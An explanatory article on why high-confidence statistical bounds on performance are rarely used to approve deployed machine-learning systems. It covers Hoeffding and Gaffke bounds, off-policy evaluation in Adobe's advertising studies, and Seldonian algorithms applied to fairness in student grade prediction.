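# Why High-Confidence Performance Bounds Are Rare in Deployed Machine Learning

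## What a high-confidence performance bound is

A high-confidence performance bound is a limit, computed from data, on how bad a system's true performance could be, and it holds with at least a chosen probability. For accuracy the bound is a lower limit, for example "with 95% confidence, this system is right at least 84% of the time". For crash rates or financial losses it is an upper limit. Statisticians have had such bounds since the 1930s. In machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, researchers have had methods since about 2015 for computing them for systems that make decisions, such as which advertisement to show or how much insulin to give. However, published accounts of systems in use seldom describe a release that depended on one.

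True performance here means the average score over all the cases a system could encounter in use. Nobody observes this average, so a team estimates it from a sample. If the system gets 90 of 100 test cases right, its average score of 0.90 is a point estimate, a single best guess that doesn't indicate how far off it may be. Another 100 cases might give 0.86 or 0.93, and for a team that relies on such scores, true performance will be lower than the score roughly half the time.

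A bound is lower than the 0.90, but its risk of error is known. Statisticians write that risk as δ (delta), the largest probability of a wrong bound that the user will accept. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. This probability describes the procedure rather than any one result. If many teams each drew a fresh sample and computed the bound, no more than about one in twenty would get a number above the true performance.

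### Hoeffding's bound

The simplest bound of this kind comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take n independent scores, each between 0 and 1, with average $\bar{X}$. Then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean μ satisfies

$$\mu \ge \bar{X} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The square root is the margin, and it depends only on δ and the number of scores. At δ = 0.05, the margin for 100 cases is about 0.12, so the system that got 90 of 100 right has a Hoeffding bound of 0.78. The margin falls to about 0.039 with 1,000 cases and to 0.01 with about 15,000.

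In this formula, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens the margin by only about half, because δ enters through a logarithm. Halving the margin at the same confidence level, however, takes four times the data.

When scores run from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the margin grows in proportion to the range, as in the general form that Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, give:

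$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A range ten times as wide makes the margin ten times as wide. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so bringing it back to its original size takes a hundred times as much data. This matters a great deal for decision systems but hardly at all for plain accuracy, where the range is always 1.

### Exact and approximate bounds

Hoeffding's bound is exact: it holds at any sample size, whatever the distribution of scores within the range. Phan and colleagues call this property guaranteed coverage, and they point out that two of the commonest tools in statistics lack it. Student's t-test treats the sample average as if it followed the normal bell curve, which is nearly true for large samples and can be badly false for small or lopsided ones. With the bootstrap, a computer draws thousands of new samples from the original one, with replacement, and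 takes the bound from the spread of their averages. Both give approximate bounds, which are usually tighter. Here are the 95% lower bounds for two test results:

| Method | Kind | 90 of 100 right | 100 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | exact | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Clopper–Pearson (yes/no scores only) | exact | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Student's t | approximate | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap (percentile) | approximate | 0.85 | 1.00 |

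The approximations fail in the last column. A perfect run leaves no spread in the data, so the t-test and the bootstrap both return a lower bound of 100%. But a system with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of a perfect run on 100 cases, so the supposed 5% risk of error is really 13%. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) reports a similar failure in simulations, where Student-t bounds with a nominal confidence of 80% could hold as little as 60% of the time.

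Exact bounds can err just as far in the cautious direction. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean, over 100,000 trials. Their exact bound was never wrong, although a 95% bound is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The error rate of a bootstrap that corrects for skew stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. The paper calls both approximate methods "semi-safe" and notes that medical researchers routinely rely on this kind of bootstrap.

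Recent work has changed what is known about how loose an exact bound has to be. In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a method that, for a lower bound, adds a zero to the list of n scores, gives the n + 1 values random weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average. This is repeated many times with new weights, and the 95% lower bound is the level that 5% of the averages fall below. The bound was remarkably tight in practice, but for years nobody could prove that it was valid. Vlassis and Thomas have now done so, and *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) restates their theorem in terms of confidence bounds. On yes/no scores the method reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) shows that on other bounded scores, the interval's width approaches that of the normal-curve interval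 as the sample grows. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) supplies free software for the method.

For a system that is right nine times in ten, Hoeffding's margin on a large sample is about two and a half times the normal-curve margin, so a team that uses Hoeffding needs about six times the data for the same precision. Gaffke's method removes the need for nearly all of that extra data. For yes/no accuracy, teams could already avoid it without Gaffke's method. Looseness is therefore not a good reason to leave a bound off an ordinary test score.

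### Judging one policy from another's records

A decision system is harder to evaluate than a model that can be scored against known answers, because the records show only what followed from the actions the system took. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The return is the total reward from one sequence of decisions, and a policy's performance is its expected return. The obvious way to measure performance is to run the policy, but that can be expensive or dangerous if the policy is bad.

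Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate how a new one, the evaluation policy, would perform without running it live. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a lower confidence bound to the estimate, which existing methods for sequences of decisions had lacked.

The calculation uses an importance weight, which is the evaluation policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the behaviour policy's. Suppose a website shows each visitor offer A or offer B. The behaviour policy picks at random, showing A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Of 1,000 visitors, 900 saw A and 360 of them bought, while 100 saw B and 60 of them bought, so the behaviour policy earned 0.42 purchases per visitor. The evaluation policy would always show B, so the weight is 0/0.9 = 0 on every A record and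 1/0.1 = 10 on every B record. Multiplying each outcome by its weight and averaging over all 1,000 visitors gives an estimate of 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.60 purchases per visitor, which is the purchase rate among those who saw B. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) proves that such estimates are right on average as long as the behaviour policy gives some chance to every action the evaluation policy might take.

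The bound is loose because weighted outcomes in this example range from 0 to 10. With 1,000 records, the Hoeffding margin is 0.39 and the lower bound is 0.21, half the current policy's purchase rate. Matching the margin of a live trial on 1,000 visitors would take 100,000 logged visitors. With only 100 records and the same estimate, the lower bound would be −0.62. Purchase rates can't be negative, so this bound is true but uninformative, and statisticians call such a bound vacuous.

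Better inequalities help somewhat. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the largest weight, even when the two policies agree on nearly everything, and Agarwal and Kakade call the result "remarkably crude". Bernstein's inequality also accounts for how much the weighted outcomes vary. In the example, it reduces the margin to about 0.20 and raises the lower bound to 0.40, still just below the current policy's 0.42.

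In a case this simple, an analyst could ignore the weights and compute a bound from the 100 B records alone, with a margin of 0.12. Weights become useful when the probabilities differ from visitor to visitor. They also get much larger when a policy makes many decisions in a row, because the weights of the separate steps are multiplied together. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that exact off-policy bounds require too much data for fields such as robotics, where data are scarce, and uses approximate bootstrap bounds instead.

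### What the guarantee rests on

Even an exact bound is exact only under its assumptions, and the formula gives no warning when one of them fails.

The records have to be independent. A thousand questions about fifty documents may carry much less information than n = 1,000 suggests, because a system that misreads a document tends to miss all the questions about it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that tests of language models often have this structure and that large independent samples are rare in them. The records may also come from groups with different true means. In that case, the theorem behind Gaffke's bound covers the largest of those means and not their average, as *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* points out.

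A high-confidence bound requires some quantities to be known, or at least to have known limits. Hoeffding's bound requires the lowest and highest possible score. Importance weights require the probability with which the old policy took each action. A website can log that probability, but a doctor's notes don't contain it. The system under test must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Thomas and colleagues show that if a team tests two policies on the same records and releases whichever passes, the risk of error can be as high as 2δ, and searching over hundreds of policies raises it much further.

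A bound also applies only to the score being measured, such as accuracy on exam questions, which may not be the quantity people care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that 12.3% took their test items solely from readily accessible datasets. δ does not account for the gap between such a sample and the task it stands for.

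Finally, conditions in use have to resemble the conditions that produced the data. A difference between them is called distribution shift. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when the world changes over time, and they mention that advertisers commonly retrain their systems every day because of such change. More data from the old conditions will not help, because it only narrows the margin around an estimate that is wrong for the new conditions.

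### How rare the bounds are

Nobody seems to have taken a census of the evidence used to approve deployed machine-learning systems for release. The closest sources are a few surveys and interview studies, and none of them covers this directly.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, programs in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks. It drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people behind 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 31 respondents who reported how they evaluate their systems, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used another language model as a judge. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to two versions of a system. These answers describe who or what does the checking, so they don't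 show whether any team computed a bound from the results. The paper warns against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common these practices are.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve started with informal "vibe checks". One had settled on the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, because it was "the easiest way to have one number", and another called the team's practice "not at all scientific". Neither seems likely to report a δ. However, the sample is small and leans towards teams without dedicated evaluation staff, and these teams work in an area where even defining a good output is difficult.

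Research gives practitioners few examples to follow. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) describes confidence intervals and hypothesis tests as less explored in that field. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends a "deployment gate" that holds a policy back until the data support it well enough, but this recommendation does not show whether practitioners use one.

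Outside machine learning, engineers of critical systems such as railway signals write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Researchers have proposed many ways to quantify confidence in these arguments. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners. Two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 viewed such methods negatively. Only six had used confidence results of any kind, numerical or not, to support a decision to deploy.

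These numbers often start from experts' subjective probabilities and are not statistical bounds. Some of the sharpest criticism was about that subjectivity, and it would not apply to a bound computed from test data. Other complaints are more relevant to such bounds. Thirteen participants named the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, twelve named the lack of usable guidance, and one worried about having to defend the mathematics to a regulator.

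*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes at least one clear counter-example, a tool that tests each new version of a model against a condition written by the model's developers, such as beating the old version by two percentage points. The tool calculates how many test cases the condition requires, uses Hoeffding-type inequalities to replace each point estimate with a confidence interval, and returns true, false or unknown. The user decides whether "unknown" counts as a pass or a fail. Over two years, the tool's uses included production applications at technology companies that the paper does not name.

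The claim that high-confidence bounds are rare rests on published accounts, and companies have little reason to publish their release criteria. The number of systems that had to clear such a bound is therefore unknown, and probably higher than the published number. Methods for computing these bounds have existed for a decade, though, so it still needs explaining why so few organisations have described requiring one.

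High-confidence bounds may be rare because they are too loose, so far below the estimate that they would block good systems along with bad ones. Another possible explanation is that their assumptions fail in real use, in which case the stated 95% confidence means little. They may also need too much data or expert time. Or organisations may have no reason to ask for them, because nobody with power over the release requires one.

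## Bounds from logged data in Adobe's online advertising

Online advertising is better suited to off-policy bounds than most fields. A busy site can log the probability with which its policy chose each advert and collect data from hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, and the harm from a bad policy is financial. Thomas and colleagues developed high-confidence off-policy evaluation partly at Adobe Research and tested it on an advertising problem. Adobe Target, one of the company's products, chooses adverts for individual visitors to clients' websites.

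Most systems that recommend adverts pick whichever one the visitor is most likely to click now. Reinforcement learning can also take later visits into account. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, give the example of a car maker's website that shows a finance offer and a servicing deal first and keeps the discount for later. To judge such a policy, an analyst needs each user's whole series of visits, called a trajectory, which records what the site knew about the user at each visit, which advert it showed, and whether the user clicked. Theocharous and colleagues capped trajectories at 20 visits because few users came back more often than that.

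### How the weights grow

Suppose a site has two adverts, A and B, and its old policy chooses between them by a fair coin flip at each visit. The new policy always shows A. A visit where the old policy showed A has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and a visit where it showed B has a weight of 0. The weights of a user's visits multiply together, so a user who saw A on all 20 visits has a weight of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Every other user with 20 visits has a weight of 0.

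About one user in a million will have seen A 20 times in a row. A log of 2 million users would contain about two of them, and the estimate for the new policy would depend entirely on those two. The estimate would be zero clicks per user if neither clicked on anything, and 0.52 if they made a single click between them. Neither estimate is much use if the true figure is nearer 0.09, as it was in Adobe's study.

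The weights grow far more slowly when the new policy stays close to the old one. A policy that showed A 60% of the time would have a weight of at most 1.2 per visit, and at most 38 over 20 visits. A small change is therefore much easier to certify, but it usually improves performance less.

Using one weight for a whole trajectory causes part of the problem. A click on the third visit can't depend on adverts shown later, so the analyst can weight it by the first three visits only. In the coin-flip example, a click on the first visit would then have a weight of 2, with about a million users to draw on, and only a click on the 20th visit would have a weight of a million. This per-decision weighting helps most with early clicks, but the reason for using reinforcement learning in advertising was its effect on later ones.

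### Cutting off the tail

Thomas and colleagues first scale each trajectory's return to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the trajectory's weight. Most of these weighted returns are close to zero and a few are enormous, so their distribution has a long upper tail. Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible value, so it is useless here even if no value that large ever appears.

The method replaces every weighted return above a chosen cutoff c with c. With a cutoff of 100, a weighted return of 316 counts as 100. Capping never raises a value, so the true mean of the capped returns can't be higher than the new policy's true performance. A lower bound on that mean is therefore also a lower bound on the true performance. An upper bound computed this way would not be valid, because the large returns that were capped could put the true performance above it.

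When all trajectories share one cutoff, the theorem in the paper comes down to this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance ρ satisfies

$$\rho \ge \bar{Y} - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ and s are the average and the standard deviation of the n cut values. The middle term is a margin for the spread of the data. The last term is a margin for the range, and it contains the cutoff c where older inequalities have the largest possible weighted return.

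A high cutoff makes the last term large, while a low one removes so much of the tail that $\bar{Y}$ falls well below the true performance. The best value lies in between and depends on the data, but the theorem requires the analyst to choose the cutoff without looking at the data in the formula. An analyst who tried many cutoffs and kept the one with the highest bound would tend to pick one that happened to suit that sample, and the bound would be wrong more often than δ allows.

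Thomas and colleagues therefore use one twentieth of the trajectories to predict which cutoff will give the highest bound, and compute the bound on the rest. They chose that fraction because it worked well in early trials, and they describe the scheme as ad hoc. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Thomas set aside one fifth instead, reasoning that this could waste at most 20% of the data.

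### What the cut achieves

The paper compares four inequalities on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It uses 100,000 simulated trajectories of up to 20 steps under one policy to evaluate another. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest in the sample was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion, because the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities could be almost 3 at each of the 20 steps.

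| Inequality | Largest value it depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible, over a billion | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | largest possible, over a billion | −129,703 |
| Anderson | largest observed, about 316 | 0.055 |
| Tail cut | chosen cutoff, best at about 100 | 0.154 |

True performance lies between 0 and 1 here, so the two negative bounds are vacuous. Empirical Bernstein does better than Hoeffding because its range term shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$, but that is still far too slow for a range of a billion. Hoeffding's bound would need more than $10^{21}$ trajectories to reach 0.154. Anderson's inequality avoids the problem by using the sample's whole distribution, but it requires all the data to come from a single behaviour policy, which a company that occasionally updates its policy won't have for long.

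All four bounds were computed from the same trajectories. The first three were loose because of the inequalities used, and a better inequality removed most of the looseness.

### The advertising study

The advertising test used a simulator that Adobe's in-house software fitted to data from the website of one of the 50 largest US companies by revenue. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day. The simulator described each user with 31 numbers, and at each of 20 steps the policy chose between two groups of adverts. When the policy chose either group with equal probability, only about 0.38% of steps produced a click, so most trajectories contained no clicks.

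The old policy produced about 0.0765 clicks per user over the 20 steps. A new policy from an in-house learning algorithm produced about 0.086, a gain of 12%. These true values came from running each policy in the simulator for a million trajectories.

From 2 million trajectories generated under the old policy, the tail-cut method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's performance. The old policy's performance was 0.0765, so the guaranteed gain was under 1%, which the researchers called "only a minor improvement that may not warrant the high overhead costs" of deployment. They generated 3 million more trajectories, and the bound from all 5 million was 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of 5%. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

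The gap between the bound and the true value fell from 0.009 to 0.0057, as the square-root rule predicts for two and a half times as much data. If that trend continued, certifying three quarters of the true gain would take about 28 million trajectories. A site of this size might collect them in a few months, but its users and adverts could both change in that time.

The paper calls the result "an exceptionally compelling argument for deployment". The result is good evidence that the bound is tight, but not that the assumptions behind it hold. The simulator produces independent trajectories, its rules stay fixed, and the old policy's probabilities are known exactly, so every condition for the guarantee was true by construction. The deployment that the paper then reports, which collected another million trajectories with the new policy, also took place in the simulator.

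### From testing a policy to finding one

A team whose bound is too low will naturally want to try another policy, but repeated tries on the same data raise the risk of error. "High Confidence Policy Improvement," by Thomas and colleagues, combines the search and the test in one algorithm. The user supplies a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and a maximum error probability, δ. The algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate, then tests that single candidate on the rest. If the lower bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

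For each possible policy, the search algorithm predicts the lower bound on the test data, and it looks for the best policy among those likely to pass the test. With few trajectories, this tends to produce candidates that look excellent on the search data and then fail the test. The algorithm therefore blends each candidate with the old policy. In an equal blend, an action that the old policy took 40% of the time must be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. Blending was meant to stop the search from fitting chance patterns in the data, but it also keeps the importance weights small.

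On mountain car, the exact bound never led to a change of policy with 50 trajectories. It produced an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the algorithm used cross-validation to choose the amount of blending. Cross-validation repeatedly fits on part of the data and checks on the rest. A version that updated its policy repeatedly and used the bootstrap found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. With every kind of bound, the algorithm wrongly declared fewer than 0.6% of policies safe, far below the permitted 5%.

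In an advertising simulator fitted to a different company's data, 3,000 trajectories were enough for even the exact bound to show improvement. The two advertising studies aren't directly comparable, but part of the difference from the earlier study's 2 million is probably that this algorithm could choose policies that were predicted to pass, while the policy in the earlier study was fixed in advance.

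The inventors recommended a version of the repeated algorithm that reuses old test data in later tests. Strictly speaking, this breaks the guarantee after the first change of policy, because earlier test results have by then influenced which policies the algorithm considers. They expected the caution built into the exact bound to outweigh this error. They also argued that if conditions are changing, the t-test's false assumption of a bell curve may matter less than the assumption of fixed conditions, which the exact bound also makes. This seems a fair point, and it weakens the case for using much more data to get an exact bound.

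Approximate bounds can also fail. Thomas got his tightest results by combining the bootstrap with weights divided by their total. With few trajectories, this estimate is close to the old policy's performance, and it moves gradually toward the new policy's as trajectories are added. In a small grid world, when the new policy was worse than the old one, the bounds were too high much more than 5% of the time. Thomas considered this tolerable for deciding whether to switch, because a bound near the old policy's performance would seldom make a worse policy look better.

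Better weighting also helped the exact method. In the thesis's advertising test, which used a form of per-decision weighting, 100,000 trajectories gave a lower bound of 0.00447 clicks per advert shown, above the old policy's observed 0.00432. The earlier paper's test required 2 million trajectories to show a gain, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

### Tighter bounds since 2019

Later researchers have mostly worked on one-step decisions, where each record has a single weight, so no weights are multiplied together. Even for these decisions, *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) describes the older intervals as either narrow but unreliable, or reliable but "too wide to be useful".

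The paper's own method considers every combination of weights and rewards that could plausibly have produced the log and in which the weights average exactly 1, as they must in the long run. The lower bound is the worst performance among those combinations. It stays below 100% even after a perfect run of rewards, where a t-test or a simple bootstrap would fail. The interval is much narrower than a reliable older one, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. In experiments, the error rate approached the permitted level from below.

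Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, tested that method and found it too optimistic at small values of δ. They derived a bound that holds at any sample size and needs no cutoff. It divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards, and then corrects for the bias this introduces. The proof covers problems in which exactly one action is right in each situation.

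In one simulation, 10,000 records had an effective sample size of 655, so they carried about as much information as 655 records from the new policy. Hoeffding's margin would be 0.012 for 10,000 live trials and 0.05 for 655. At high confidence levels, the new bound was the tightest of the four finite-sample bounds compared. But all four were below the true value in all 100 repetitions, while a 95% lower bound can exceed it in about five, so the bounds could still be tightened with a better inequality.

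Kuzborskij and colleagues turned eight public classification datasets into decision problems, and one of the older bounds was vacuous on seven of them. On two datasets every bound was vacuous at 99% confidence, so they lowered the confidence level to 95% to get usable results. Where the bounds worked, they could help choose a better policy. On one dataset, picking the policy with the highest lower bound earned an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.21 for picking the policy with the highest standard point estimate.

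In the bounds for whole trajectories, the spread term of the tail-cut formula is about 1.65 times the normal-curve margin at 95% confidence. Once the sample is large enough that the cut and the range term matter little, switching to the normal curve would therefore reduce the data required by a factor of about 2.7. That gain is useful but small compared with the improvement from −5,831,000 to 0.154. The remaining margin depends on the spread of the weighted returns, which is large whenever the old policy seldom did what the new one would do.

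Adding synthetic data does not reliably narrow the interval. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on part of the log, uses it to simulate trajectories under the new policy, and corrects the model's errors with real trajectories from the rest. In an inventory-control simulator, this shrank the 95% interval only from about 1,930 to 1,918 units wide. The interval was a quarter narrower in a simulated treatment problem and no narrower in a robot-control task. The correction still relies on importance weights, so it brings back most of their spread. Simply pooling real and synthetic trajectories in the inventory problem shrank the interval to 55 units, but it then missed the true value.

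Steier's survey of guarantees in reinforcement learning describes the same limit more generally. When an algorithm learns from a fixed log, the amount of data it needs grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the log covers the situations the new policy would encounter. If the coefficient is infinite, no amount of data is enough without further assumptions. For example, if a site never showed advert A, its log can't support a useful bound on a policy that always shows A, however many users the log contains.

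### Real logs and live use

Adobe researchers Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh computed bounds from the logs of two banks' websites in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*. One bank's campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the other's had twelve offers and 4 million. Each site had assigned some users to a policy that picked offers at random, and only those users' records were suitable for the bounds. These records covered about 20,000 interactions at the first bank and 250,000 at the second.

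The new policies showed their preferred offer 90% of the time. If the random policy was equally likely to show each of the first bank's seven offers, a visit where it showed the preferred one had a weight of 6.3, and the weights of two such visits by the same user multiplied to about 40. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so long products of weights were rare. This made the bounds easier to compute but left little evidence about the long-term effects that the policies were meant to exploit.

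Making a new policy more random, and thus more like the logged one, tightened the bound but also made the policy worse. Theocharous and colleagues also used the bounds during training to decide which version of a policy to keep, and held back separate users for the final test. In their shorter account of the first bank's campaign, they called the exact bound "safe but overly conservative". The t-test and the bootstrap seemed to rank the policies clearly, and they suggested that a company could use such bounds to choose its best policy without expensive A/B tests.

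Neither account of the bank campaigns reports that a bank used one of these policies with customers, and neither simulator study reports a live release. Adobe may have used the bounds without publishing that it did. The 2015 paper on off-policy evaluation mentions that companies widely used Adobe Marketing Cloud, the suite that includes Adobe Target, but a company can use the suite without computing such a bound.

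*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) examines marketing data from a large hotel and entertainment company and concludes that predictions of a policy's future performance must account for changing conditions. It estimates how the policy would have done in each past period and projects the trend forward, which considerably reduced the error of the estimates. But this forecast depends on assumptions about how the trend will continue, and a bound computed from old logs under fixed conditions doesn't protect against errors in those assumptions.

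An advertiser could also compare the policies in a live experiment. If clicks are roughly independent, an experiment with about 11,000 users on each policy would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.0765 and 0.086 at 95% confidence, whereas the bound from logs needed 2 million users to show any gain. The experiment would have exposed 11,000 people to an untested policy, but even if that policy had halved the number of clicks, the loss would have been about 420 clicks.

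## Seldonian algorithms for student grades and insulin doses

A bad insulin dosing policy can put a patient in a coma, so testing dosing policies live is much harder to justify than testing advertising policies, where a bad one loses some clicks. The score that the algorithm maximises may also not measure the harm. For example, a dosing policy could improve a patient's average blood sugar and still cause dangerous lows more often.

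*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed a framework for machine learning algorithms that, with high confidence, keep a harm chosen by the user within limits. It called these algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The policy-improvement algorithm from the advertising work is a special case in which the only harm is a drop in performance.

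### The constraint

The user chooses a measure of harm, g, and a probability, δ. The value of g is positive if a model behaves unacceptably, and zero or negative otherwise. For a program that predicts students' grades, g might be the gap between its average errors for men and for women, minus a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. The algorithm a takes a data set D and returns a model a(D), and it must satisfy

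$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

As with any high-confidence bound, the 95% describes the procedure, here the whole algorithm, and not the particular model that it returns.

An algorithm that can't reach the required confidence returns "no solution found", which the framework treats as acceptable behaviour. The 95% guarantee therefore limits how often a run returns a bad model (δ = 5%), but the share of bad models among those returned can be higher. Suppose 1,000 universities run the algorithm on small data sets and 960 of them get no solution. All 40 models that the others receive could be unfair without violating the guarantee, because 40 is less than 5% of 1,000. The published experiments were far from this worst case, but the distinction matters to users whose data seldom produce a solution.

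### Moving the burden to the designer

The usual way to discourage a harm is to subtract a penalty for it from the objective, and the user has to choose the penalty's weight. Thomas and colleagues use simulated job applicants from two groups to show why this choice is hard. Average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a résumé score measures each applicant's aptitude with random noise. Because the scores are noisy, the most accurate prediction of aptitude is only two thirds of the score. Predictions therefore average 0.67 for group A, which is 0.33 too low, and −0.67 for group B, which is 0.33 too high. More data would not remove these errors, because even the best possible predictor from these scores has them.

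Reducing the gap to 0.1 took a penalty weight of about 4.9. The researchers could find that weight because they could simulate as much data as they liked, which a real user can't do. But an employer can choose a tolerance of 0.1 without any data analysis, because it is in the same units as the predictions.

The researchers conclude that an algorithm's designer should take on the work of keeping it safe. People who apply machine learning are often experts in medicine or education, not statistics. According to *AI Safety*, UMass' web page about the project, people should respond to a failure by asking how researchers could have designed the algorithm to let the user avoid the harm, not what the user did wrong.

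This is a good argument about who should do the statistics, but the user still has to choose g and δ and supply data that resemble the conditions of use. Whoever controls the release also has to accept "no solution found" as a possible output.

### From data to a decision

The framework's basic algorithm works like the policy-improvement algorithm. It chooses one candidate model using 20% of the data and tests it on the other 80%. During candidate selection, one version doubles the margin it expects in the test, because a model that barely passes on the first part would often fail on the second.

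The candidate passes the safety test if an upper bound on g, at confidence 1 − δ, is zero or lower. The guarantee comes entirely from this test, so a poor search for candidates leads to more refusals without increasing the number of harmful models.

The safety test can use an exact bound or an approximate one. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on "reasonable but false assumptions", such as the normal distribution assumed in Student's t-test. On the simulated job applicants, the exact version, which used Hoeffding's inequality, needed about 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. The exact version never returned a model that broke the limit, and the t-test version returned one less than 5% of the time.

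### Why the exact test refuses

A hypothetical safety test shows where a difference of this size comes from. Suppose a university tries out a grade predictor on 4,000 men and 4,000 women. Grades run from 0 to 4, so errors can run from −4 to 4, a span of 8 points, but their standard deviation is only 0.7. The university wants 95% confidence that the average errors for men and women differ by at most 0.1. The test needs an upper and a lower limit for each group, and each of these four limits gets a quarter of δ, or 0.0125. The margins for one group are

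$$\text{Hoeffding: } 8\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.0125)}{2 \times 4000}} \approx 0.19 \qquad \text{t-test: } 2.24 \times \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx 0.025$$

If the observed gap is 0.02, the upper bound on the true gap is 0.02 plus the margins of both groups:

| Method | Kind | Margin per group | Upper bound on the gap | Result at a tolerance of 0.1 | People per group needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
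| Hoeffding | exact | 0.19 | 0.39 | no solution found | about 88,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | exact | 0.06 | 0.14 | no solution found | about 7,100 |
| Student's t | approximate | 0.025 | 0.07 | passes | about 1,500 |

Because most errors are far smaller than the 8-point span allows, empirical Bernstein cuts the data requirement by a factor of about twelve while keeping the bound exact. Thomas and colleagues suggest it as an improvement to their classifiers. Gaffke's method would bring the exact margin close to that of the t-test. For averages like these, most of the extra data is needed because of Hoeffding's inequality rather than because the bound must be exact.

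### Student grades

The grade study used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. Each algorithm predicted a student's average grade over the first three university semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. Thomas and colleagues ran three t-test versions of their algorithm with a tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, and the gaps were between 0.01 and 0.03.

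Overall accuracy was slightly lower than with the standard methods. A simple penalty could also shrink the gap. The gap was still 0.26 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and fell to 0.04 with a weight of 1, but even that weight did not keep it within 0.05 reliably enough. Users would have had to find a suitable weight themselves.

The researchers left out one student at a time and trained on the other 43,302, and their algorithms returned a model every time. This shows that the method works on this data set, but because the training sets were almost identical, it is little evidence of how often the method would fail on new data sets.

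A second experiment gives better evidence on that point. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity: the model predicts success for similar shares of men and women.
- Disparate impact: the lower of those two shares is at least 80% of the higher.
- Equal opportunity: among students who succeed, the model wrongly predicts failure at similar rates for men and women.
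- Predictive equality: among students who don't succeed, it wrongly predicts success at similar rates.
- Equalized odds: both kinds of error have similar rates.

For each definition and training set size, the researchers ran 250 trials, each time training on a new sample of students and testing the model on others. In every case, the exact and approximate Seldonian classifiers both broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5% of trials. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it under at least one definition. Some of those tests used definitions the methods were not built to enforce, but on small samples the methods often failed to meet the definitions they were built for too.

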